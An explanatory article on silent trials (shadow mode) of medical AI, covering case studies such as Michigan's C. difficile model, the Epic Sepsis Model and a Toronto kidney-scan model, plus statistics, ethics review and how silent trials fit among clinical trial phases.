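# Silent trials and shadow mode: testing AI on live data before it is used

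## What a silent trial is

A silent trial tests a medical AI system on live patient data in the setting where a hospital plans to use it, without showing its outputs to anyone who makes decisions about care. Hospitals run these trials on models that have already done well on old records, to find out whether they still do well on the ward before anyone acts on their outputs.

University of Michigan Health ran a silent trial from July 2020 to June 2021. Its model predicts which inpatients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Every day the model gave each adult in the study a risk score, based on laboratory results, medications, vital signs and other entries in the electronic record. The scores went to a secure server that only the researchers opened, so doctors and nurses treated patients without seeing the scores. At the end of the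 year, Ötles, Oh and colleagues compared the scores from 26,864 hospital stays with what happened to the patients, who tested positive in 188 of those stays (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021).

This was a silent trial because the cases were live, the model ran in its intended setting, and its scores could not affect care. The usual way to test a medical model is retrospective validation, which uses records collected before the test began and meets only the last of these conditions.

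Live cases matter because old records are more complete than new ones. At Michigan, an entry in the electronic record took between a day and a week to reach the research warehouse that supplied the team's training data, and staff sometimes enter vital signs late and backdate them. A model tested on the warehouse can therefore use values that would not have been available at the time of prediction. Prospective testing, on cases that arrive after the test has started, removes that advantage. It also exposes a mistake that *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes as common, which is choosing test patients by criteria that become known only after the moment of prediction. For example, a study might leave out everyone who went home the next day, but a live system cannot identify those patients in advance.

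In its intended setting, a model depends on the systems and workflow around it. Something has to trigger each prediction, such as a doctor's click to order a blood test, and that trigger determines which patients the model scores. Data feeds have to work. Michigan's failed on 10 of 356 days, and the model produced no scores on those days. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) also consider timing, because a correct prediction is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has had to decide.

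Keeping the model's outputs away from care makes a test on the ward as safe as a test on old records, though it adds no information that those records lack. It also stops the model's warnings from changing the outcomes used to judge it. If a model warns of a cardiac arrest, a nurse acts on the warning and the arrest never happens, the log shows a false alarm. If nobody sees the warning, the outcome is the one that ordinary care would have produced.

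Campanella and colleagues also require the model to be frozen, with its weights, thresholds and input processing unchanged throughout the test. Otherwise the results come from a mixture of versions, and the hospital may end up using none of them.

Silent trials have several other names. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". Some hospitals use "silent deployment" or "silent-running mode", and software engineers in any field, including medicine, call it "shadow mode".

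### Why good results on old records may not carry over

The Michigan team measured how much worse its model performed on live data, and why. The team mainly used the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, where lower is better. After the trial, the researchers extracted the trial year's data again, this time from the research warehouse, which let them separate the effect of a new year from the effect of a new data source.

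| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

With the warehouse as the source in both years, the AUROC rose by 0.005. Switching the same patients from the warehouse to the live feed lowered it by 0.016, for a net loss of 0.011. The Brier score also worsened, but mostly because of the change of year. The changes of year and source are both forms of dataset drift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives.

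The loss in AUROC is small and could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056. The mismatch in the inputs is harder to dismiss. Of the model's 8,070 input features, 77% differed between the warehouse and the live feed on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. This model performed fairly well despite the mismatch, but another might not, and its developers could not tell from the warehouse data alone. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues ran twelve models silently and also found that live performance differed from the retrospective estimates.

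The gap was larger for the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic records, released the model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but when researchers at Michigan tested the model on close to 40,000 of their own hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, the AUROC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

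Most of the explanation lies in the reference standard, the diagnosis or outcome against which researchers judge an output right or wrong. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and billing habits vary. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model could get credit for cases a doctor had already spotted. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A silent trial would have made the hospital choose a definition and look at its own results before the alerts began. It would not have settled the disagreement by itself, since a hospital that judged the live scores against billing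 codes could also have made the model look better than it was.

Those figures describe the original version of the model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The original version, which kept running silently in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

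Even the better model's performance varied between health systems. To flag 60% of true cases (a sensitivity of 60%), one health system would have had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. The positive predictive value at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that used its neighbour's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or far too few, a problem it can detect cheaply by running a silent trial. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's tools, mostly in their first versions, also performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the vendor's own.

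### Who may see the outputs

Some studies that call themselves silent do show the AI's outputs to people. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes its trial as a silent deployment. PEACH is a chatbot that helps staff at Singapore General Hospital prepare patients for surgery. It combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, with 35 of the hospital's protocols. In the trial, five nurses and five junior doctors handled their cases as usual and asked a senior doctor when they were unsure. They could put the question to the chatbot and read its answer only after they had settled a decision.

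Whether PEACH counts as a silent trial depends on the definition. Campanella and colleagues require that the predictions stay hidden from clinicians, which was not the case in PEACH. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) requires only that the clinical team not receive the results at the time of treatment, so PEACH qualifies under that definition.

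The stricter wording has some merit. In Singapore the barrier depended on ten people following steps in order, and a clinician who reads a worrying answer can reopen a decision. Answers can also influence later cases. PEACH wrongly advised stopping empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of three, and a nurse who had read that might remember it with the next patient. PEACH is probably best described as a silent trial with a weak barrier, because the barrier protected the current decision but not later ones.

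Staff asked 80 questions during the trial, and the chatbot answered 78 correctly. The researchers later entered the same questions twice more, for a total of 240 answers, and counted four "hallucinations", their term for errors that could harm a patient. They traced the empagliflozin error to a protocol that named only a related drug, reworded the protocol and asked the question three more times. All three new answers were right, which left one hallucination in 240. Only 80 of the answers came from live use, and the drop from four hallucinations to one came from repeating the question that had exposed the fault. The repair worked on that question, but this is little evidence of how the revised chatbot would handle new patients.

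*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial protocol for the children's intensive care unit at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses signals such as heart rate from the bedside monitors to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate. Hospitals do not record "deterioration" directly, so the developers trained the model on cardiopulmonary arrests as a stand-in. The trial therefore has no ready-made reference standard. If the model raises an alarm and no arrest follows, the model may have been wrong, or the staff may have seen the danger themselves and prevented the arrest.

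The protocol uses expert judgment to fill the gap. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not directly responsible for patient care while they take part. An evaluator walks to a bed, scans a code and places the patient in a broad risk category. A tablet then shows the model's risk curve. The evaluator drags the curve's last point to where they think it should be and can type in their reasons. Because the evaluator's estimate comes first, the model cannot influence it, and the researchers can measure how much seeing the curve changes the evaluator's mind.

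The plan covers 42 beds for six months. At about 200 admissions a month, that gives up to 1,200 patients. The checks fall into three groups:

- **Performance:** how closely the model agrees with the evaluators, where it fails, whether it does worse for some age groups or first languages, and whether it drifts over time.
- **System reliability:** whether the software handles delayed or missing signals correctly, how often it goes down, and whether it keeps pace with the monitors.
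- **Usability:** whether the display sways clinicians, and whether it lets them express disagreement in enough detail.

This design fits the definition of a silent trial because the people who see the outputs do not decide on care. However, it relies on those people not sharing the outputs, and a trainee who believes a child's rising risk curve has good reason to tell a colleague.

How well a trial keeps its outputs from the people giving treatment also matters for ethics review. The Toronto ethics board waived patients' consent partly because the trial would not change the standard of care, and Singapore General Hospital's research office treated PEACH as a quality assessment that needed no ethics approval. Both decisions become somewhat harder to justify if the outputs reach the people giving treatment.

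### The state of practice

Silent trials are becoming more common, but agreement on how to run them has lagged, and no formal guidelines exist. Campanella and colleagues report that a scoping review (a survey that maps what researchers have done in a field), published in *Nature Health* in early 2026, found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review, describes huge variation in how teams ran the trials and what they measured. Some teams relied on metrics with no clinical use, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

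Individual trials differ even in where they store the outputs. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital predicted the length of stay for 1,052 heart admissions in the first half of 2024 and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam hospital that puts its risk scores for cardiology outpatients in the electronic record, where researchers can open them but clinicians are not to use them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* rules this out by requiring that outputs stay out of the medical record altogether. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, call the evidence from this stage of testing "conceptually unsettled".

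An international consortium called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is writing guidance. Melissa McCradden, who leads the consortium and is also an author of both the scoping review and the Toronto protocol, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. When she and her colleagues introduced CANAIRI, they argued that most silent trials test too little. Besides accuracy, a trial can check data security, help a hospital choose its risk thresholds, show whether the tool fits into the working day and test whether it is fair to local patients.

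If regulators required silent trials before anyone had settled what a trial must measure, a hospital could comply with the kind of bare-minimum study that the review criticizes. Another obstacle, Campanella and colleagues point out, is that teams often write new software for each trial to find eligible cases, fetch the data, run the model and recover from failures. They know of only one silent trial in the review that tested a model reading routinely stained tissue slides, their own. Their reusable trial software, STEP, is meant to spare other laboratories some of this programming. It has run at three institutions so far, but each new site still has to build and check its own connections to local data.

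## How a silent trial is run and what it can find

To run a silent trial, a hospital freezes the model, connects it to live data and logs its outputs where clinicians cannot see them. Once the hospital knows each patient's outcome, it compares the outcomes with the model's outputs, overall and for separate groups of patients. Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down which results would count as a pass.

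### The steps

The trial software STEP illustrates the first three steps. Campanella and colleagues used it to test EAGLE, a model that predicts from an image of a stained tissue slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. At set intervals, STEP searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases from a recent period. These periods can overlap, so the same slide may appear more than once. To avoid scoring it twice, STEP computes a key from the slide's identity and file location and the model's name and version, and skips any slide whose key is already recorded.

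The key also helps keep the trial to one frozen model. If the developers release a new version halfway through, its runs get new keys and the two sets of results stay separate. This works only if someone changes the version label, because STEP does not compute the key from the model's weights.

STEP sends each slide to the hospital's computers as a separate job. If the model crashes or returns an unusable result, the software records a failure, and staff can order a retry. Slides that crash a model are probably not a random sample, so leaving them out of the log would make the model look more dependable than it is. With failures recorded, a laboratory can report how many eligible cases it found, how many the model scored and how long the scoring took.

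The reference standard usually comes later and from another system. At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues wrote small programs that recheck the patient's record once the outcome should be known. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the program would check whether the patient was readmitted in that time. The cloud computing for their five-week trial of twelve models cost less than $300, but a hospital also has to pay the engineers and data scientists who build and maintain the system.

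Some outcomes take too long to arrive for a silent trial to measure, but the trial can still show how much work a system would create. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a chest X-ray system in shadow mode for two months in 2024. The system detects 124 kinds of finding, and the trusts had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for reporting. They used the trial's 13,802 live X-rays to see how much work each choice would create. A list of 18 findings would have moved up 11% of the X-rays, and a list of 41 would have moved up 38%. The team chose a list of 32, which would have moved up 22%.

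The live part of the study measured workload. Two months was too short to learn which of these patients had lung cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% did and measured sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer. The chosen list caught 96% of them. However, the older set included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so the 96% does not apply to cancers that radiologists overlook.

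Once the outcomes are known, the team can compare live performance with the earlier estimates. All twelve Stanford models had a lower AUROC on live data than on old records, with drops ranging from 0.01 for the model that predicts calcium results to 0.08 for the one that predicts sodium results. Corbin and colleagues advise hospitals to base the final decision to deploy on live performance where possible. How large a drop is acceptable depends on what the model is for, and it is easier to decide this honestly before seeing the results.

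The trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, for example, tested a model that uses data from the first day of admission to predict whether a child on the heart wards will stay for one to three days or for longer. The model was right for 88% of 302 patients from the old records and about 78% of 1,052 live admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the live results as consistent with the earlier ones, although the error rate nearly doubled, from 12% to about 22%.

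A different mix of patients explains only about one percentage point of the ten-point drop. Short stays are harder to predict, and the published figures imply that they made up about 37% of the live admissions, compared with 27% of the test set. But the model did worse on both kinds of stay, identifying 70% of the short ones (down from 79%) and 82% of the long ones (down from 91%). It might still help with planning beds, since a rule that called every stay long would have been right only about 63% of the time. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, readers can disagree about whether this result is a success.

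### A broken model and its repair

An early silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto revealed a much larger failure. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases clear up by themselves, but others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors may have to give the child a radioactive tracer and insert a catheter. The team hoped the model could distinguish the cases from ultrasound images and spare some children those tests. The reference standard was whether the child eventually had surgery.

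The clinicians considered a missed obstruction especially harmful, so the team set the alert threshold to target 90% sensitivity. On old scans that the team had held back for testing, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new scans while the clinical team worked as usual. On these 523 kidney scans, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every scan, including all 387 scans of kidneys without an obstruction. This gave it a sensitivity of 100%, so it would have passed if the team had reported only sensitivity.

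The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks of age compared with 61 in the training data. The proportion of left to right kidneys had changed. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The team first added each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG compression discards some detail and slightly changes the pixels, and the model had apparently come to depend on those changes. When the researchers saved the processed images as JPEG files and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The earlier test could not have revealed the fault because its scans came from the same JPEG collection as the training scans.

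The table follows the model through these changes. Specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model leaves unflagged.

| Test scans | Change | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans | None | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First silent trial | Images also saved as JPEG files | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
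| Second silent trial | Model also retrained with the first trial's scans | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The 0.85 was encouraging but did not prove that the repair worked. The researchers had tried several fixes on the same 523 scans and kept the one that helped, so part of the gain could have been peculiar to those scans. They then retrained the model on the old scans and the first trial's scans together, and ran a second silent trial on 711 new ones, where the AUROC was 0.91. This result is stronger evidence for the repair because nobody had used the new scans to choose a fix, but there is no way to tell from it how much the new file format and the extra training data each contributed.

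Most of the model's alarms in the second trial were false, even with an AUROC of 0.91. The trial included 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 others. At a sensitivity of 0.97, the model caught about 73 of the 75. At a specificity of 0.54, it wrongly flagged about 293 of the 636. Only 73 of its 366 alarms were therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 20%. Of the roughly 345 scans it left unflagged, only two showed a kidney that needed surgery. The model therefore looks more useful for sparing children invasive tests than for choosing who needs an operation.

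Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys, but some groups had very few. The 100% sensitivity for girls was based on six obstructed kidneys, and the 100% for children with swelling on both sides was based on one.

### Rare failures

A format error that affects every scan shows up within days, but a failure that affects one patient in a thousand may never appear in a silent trial. Suppose a model fails on each case with probability *p*, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

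(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

The silent trial planned for Toronto's intensive care unit would cover at most 1,200 patients. Even if the model failed on none of them, the trial could not exclude a failure rate of about 3 in 1,200, or one patient in 400. A failure that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 30% chance of never occurring during the trial. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 patients without a failure, which would take the unit twelve and a half years at 200 admissions a month.

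The *n* in this formula has to be the number of cases in which the failure could have happened. A model can miss an obstruction only in an obstructed kidney, so for girls in the second kidney trial, *n* is six. The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of obstructions missed. Kwong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100% for sensitivity in this group, which is far too narrow.

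Repeat scans cause a similar problem. The 711 scans came from 202 children, and the analysis treated each scan as independent. But a model that misreads one scan of a kidney is likely to misread the next. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.4% for 711 independent scans and 1.5% for 202 independent children. The right bound for repeat scans probably lies between the two.

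### Approval and consent

Hospitals disagree about whether a silent trial counts as research. The Greater Manchester trusts ran theirs as a service evaluation, a check on their own service, which did not require formal ethics approval. The Great Ormond Street study had approval from the Health Research Authority, a national body, for secondary use of patient data, although both English studies analysed anonymized data and kept the outputs away from clinicians. Stanford treated its use of live data as quality improvement.

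*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that American ethics boards match their review to three stages of development. In the first stage, developers train the model on old data. In the second, people examine the model's outputs but do not act on them, and the board has to make sure they stay out of decisions and official records. Once the outputs influence care, the study enters the third stage and needs the strictest oversight.

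*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places shadow mode in the second stage. According to the guide, most studies at this stage should qualify for expedited review. It also expects a formal decision on whether the software is a medical device, and checks for bias between groups. Silent trials don't fit this stage exactly, because they need live patient data, and Eto and colleagues describe clinical testing at this stage as separate from such data.

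The argument for a light review is that the trial changes nothing for the patient. A hospital ought to check a tool before relying on it, and a slow review might lead some hospitals to skip the check. But a hospital that classifies its own trial as a service evaluation may avoid outside questions about data security, fairness and what staff will do if a hidden output suggests a missed illness. Outside review is more useful when the seller takes part in the trial. Staff of Annalise.ai, which makes the X-ray system, co-wrote the Manchester paper.

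Individual consent is uncommon in the trials described here. Great Ormond Street did not need it under the terms of its approval, and the Toronto ethics board waived it for the intensive care trial. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, an American study that was not a silent trial, gives typical grounds for a waiver: the research posed minimal risk, the team could not practically do it without one, and the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare. A scientific reason for not requiring consent is that patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the trial might not represent everyone on whom the hospital plans to use the model.

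The case for asking is that the records belong to people who may object. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families and found that 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Among the rest, some feared that it would replace contact with the doctor and others felt they knew too little about it. The survey was about AI that contributes to care, so fewer families might object to a silent test, but they can only object if they know about it.

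Telling patients also has critics. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) argues that a duty to disclose could harm patients, because clinicians might treat disclosure as an excuse for using AI inappropriately. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that patients usually cannot opt out of automated warnings built into the medical record, and that telling patients about them does not lower the standard the tools must meet. Both arguments are about AI in use, and neither is a strong reason to keep a silent trial secret. A public notice, with a way to opt out where the hospital can manage it, seems a reasonable minimum. Requiring each patient's consent is harder to justify if the outputs stay hidden.

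### When a hidden warning may be right

If the model flags an X-ray that the radiologist called normal, and the patient has cancer, the hospital has information that could help the patient, but the trial's rules keep it from the doctor. Withholding it is hardest to defend when the product is already on the market. The Manchester system had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, so its warnings were more than an experimental model's guesses.

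The main argument for withholding warnings is that the hospital does not yet know whether they are any good, which is why it runs the trial. If the Toronto team had passed on the first kidney model's warnings, it would have raised a false alarm over all 387 scans without an obstruction, and some children might have had the tracer and the catheter unnecessarily. Acting on the warnings would also have changed the outcomes used to judge the model. Withholding them left patients no worse off than ordinary care would have. Some patients might also not want to be told. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* reports no clear consensus among patients on whether they would want this kind of information about themselves.

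These arguments weaken as the results come in. By the end of a successful trial, the team has good evidence that the model's warnings are predictive, and a list of patients whom the model flagged and the doctors did not treat. For an acute infection the list comes too late, but a slow-growing cancer may still be treatable. The trial's statistics will not distinguish these patients from false alarms. In the kidney study, the reference standard was surgery, so a child whose obstruction the surgeons had overlooked would have counted as a false alarm.

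As a compromise, a clinician outside the research team could review serious disagreements at set intervals. The clinician would look at the scan itself and contact the treating doctor only if it showed something worrying. The team would record each such case so that it could analyse the results with and without them. The hospital would also have to keep a secure link between the trial data and patients' names, because nobody could find the patient if the data were fully anonymized.

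The orthopaedic guide lists incidental findings for ethics review only in the first stage, when developers work with old images. They matter at least as much in a silent trial, because there is more often still time to help the patient. However, a trial that passes on even a few warnings is no longer completely silent, and under Eto and colleagues' scheme an ethics board could decide that it belongs in the third stage.

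## Where silent trials stand among the phases of clinical trials

A silent trial comes after tests on old records and before anyone uses the model in care. Drug development has no equivalent step, because researchers cannot test a drug on patients without giving it to them.

### Drug phases and their AI versions

Researchers test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before they give it to people. In phase 1, they look for a safe dose and side effects in 20 to 100 volunteers or patients over several months, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In phase 2, they give the drug to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with the usual treatment, typically in 1,000 to 3,000 people, and in phase 4 they watch for harm once the drug is on sale.

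In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), Park, Jackson and colleagues matched the evaluation of medical AI to these phases and added a phase 0 for invention and early testing. Kwong and colleagues describe a simpler scheme, used at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, that goes from exploratory development to a silent trial and then to clinical evaluation. The table puts the Toronto stages where they fit best.

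| Phase | Drug | AI, on the phase 0 to 4 scheme | Toronto stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Laboratory and animal tests | Study users' needs, check the data, build the model and measure its accuracy | Exploratory development |
| 1 | Safe dose and side effects | Set thresholds, test usability, evaluate on real-world data | Silent trial |
| 2 | Early signs of benefit | Intended users try the system under controlled conditions | Clinical evaluation |
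| 3 | Comparison with usual treatment | Trial of the effect on patients | Clinical evaluation |
| 4 | Monitoring after sale | Monitoring after deployment | None |

Park and colleagues do not list a silent trial. Their phase 1 comes closest, since a model built on previously collected data should then be tested on real-world data, but they do not specify whether clinicians may see the outputs. The Toronto scheme separates two stages by whether clinicians may see the outputs, but its last stage covers everything from the first cautious use to a large randomized trial.

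Like phase 1 trials, silent trials come early and carry little risk. But phase 1 volunteers take the drug, so researchers can find out whether it harms them. In a silent trial, the model's advice doesn't affect any patient's care, so the trial cannot show whether following the advice does harm. It is more like testing a drug on fresh blood samples from patients on the ward who don't receive the drug.

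This also frees silent trials from some limits on drug trials. Michigan's silent trial could cover 26,864 hospital stays because it put nobody at risk. A drug trial usually needs a separate group of people for each dose, but a silent trial can try every alert threshold on the same patients. The Greater Manchester trusts similarly compared their lists of 18, 32 and 41 findings on one set of X-rays.

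The next step is early live use, when the model's advice first affects patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out what researchers should report about this step in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, known as DECIDE-AI. It covers small studies in which clinicians use the system and their decisions affect patients. Its glossary contrasts this live use with shadow mode, so a silent trial falls just outside the guideline's scope.

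Vasey and colleagues liken early live use to phases 1 and 2 of drug trials, which would put the silent trial before phase 1. That seems a better place for it than the phase 1 row of the table, because phase 1 is when people first take the drug.

DECIDE-AI has 27 items, developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. Several reflect that clinicians now see the system's outputs. The guideline treats clinicians as study participants, alongside patients, because their experience can affect how well the system works. Researchers may revise the system during the study if they do so safely and report the changes, whereas a silent trial needs a frozen model. A comparison group is optional, since these studies are usually too small to prove a benefit. The experts expected clinicians' trust in the system to affect the results, but left it out because they knew of no accepted way to measure it.

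Larger trials come later and have their own guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) lists SPIRIT-AI for their protocols and CONSORT-AI for their results.

### What clinicians do with the output

A silent trial does not measure how clinicians respond to a model's output. According to Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, it therefore cannot directly show that a model saves pathologists time, changes their decisions or helps patients. To show these effects, researchers have to compare results when people use the tool with results from care without it.

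The same limit applies to the workload estimates from Greater Manchester. The trusts could count the X-rays that would have moved up the queue, but they could not learn whether radiologists would have read an X-ray differently, or taken longer over it, if they had known the software had flagged it.

Clinicians may get little from a model that does well on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, and the trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from it. But a silent trial would have measured only the model's own performance, and a hospital might have expected its doctors to improve to the same level.

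Clinicians may also trust a model too much. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists are misled in practice, because the researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

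Software can also mislead clinicians when it flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at test cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A silent trial can measure how many cancers the AI misses, but not how many of those a clinician would still catch while using it.

### How treatment changes the score

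Clinicians who cannot see the model's warnings still treat patients on their own initiative, and that treatment changes the model's score.

In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. The clinicians cannot see the flags, but they notice the danger in 15 of those 40 and prevent the deterioration. The record then contains 25 true alarms and 75 false ones, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 25%, although 40% of its alarms concerned patients in real danger.

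Sensitivity can change too. Suppose the model missed ten other patients who went on to deteriorate. It flagged 40 of the 50 patients in danger (80%), but in the record, it flagged only 25 of 35 (71%).

Better care makes the model look worse. If the clinicians had rescued 30 of the 40 patients instead of 15, the same model would have had a positive predictive value of 10%. A hospital that compares its results with a neighbour's could therefore blame the model for a difference caused by better care.

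The lower figure is still useful, because the 15 alarms it leaves out were correct but unnecessary. This makes 25 a better starting point than 40 for estimating how often an alarm might have made a difference. It is still not the number of patients the model would save, because the staff may have known about some of the 25 and been unable to help them, and an earlier warning might not have helped others.

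*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effect of a medical AI system on patients is a question of cause and effect. Researchers have to compare what happens with the system to what would have happened without it. A silent trial can't make this comparison because it observes only care without the system.

### Whether the alert comes before the suspicion

Clinicians' work can make a model look better than it is. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, the order goes into the patient's record, and a model can use it to predict sepsis. The prediction may be correct and use only data available at the time, but give the doctor no new information. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) warn that such models may detect the care given for a suspected disease instead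 of early signs of the disease.

This kind of information can be highly predictive. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations. The study's models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, and came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

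They also cite a test of an early Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUROC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The updated model's AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 across health systems to 0.80–0.90, when researchers stopped counting predictions at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Leaving out later predictions also changes the mix of patients and time periods, so these drops do not measure exactly how much a model's performance depends on clinicians' judgment.

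Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether an alert comes first. Before the trial, the hospital chooses a recorded event that suggests clinicians have begun to suspect the illness, such as the first order for a blood culture. The model then runs silently, and the hospital records when its score first crosses the alert threshold:

lead time = time of the chosen event − time of the alert

A positive lead time means the alert came first. The hospital reports how often this happened and how early the alerts came. It then repeats the analysis with other events, such as the first written mention of a suspicion, because the choice of event can change the result.

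An early alert may also come before there is anything to recognize. To find out, reviewers read the patient's record as it stood at set times, without seeing later entries, the outcome or the model's output. They judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. In an invented case, the reviewers answer no for 06:00 and yes for 12:00, and a doctor orders a culture at 17:00. The problem became recognizable at some point between 06:00 and 12:00. The time of the alert then determines what the hospital can conclude:

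- **05:00:** the model predicted a change that was not yet recognizable.
- **09:00:** the order of events is uncertain, because the problem may or may not have been recognizable by then.
- **14:00:** the model recognized the problem three hours before the doctor's order.
- **18:00:** the alert came an hour after the order, too late to prompt it.

The outputs have to stay hidden for this to work. A doctor who saw the 14:00 alert might order the culture because of it, and the hospital could not tell when the doctor would have become suspicious without it.

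A positive lead time is weak evidence by itself. A doctor may worry about a patient for hours before ordering anything, and some orders are routine rather than prompted by suspicion. A model that raised an alarm for every patient on admission would always do so before the doctor ordered anything, which is why Yang and colleagues also require the hospital to report false alarms. They have not tried the full method on patient data, so we don't yet know how well reviewers would agree.

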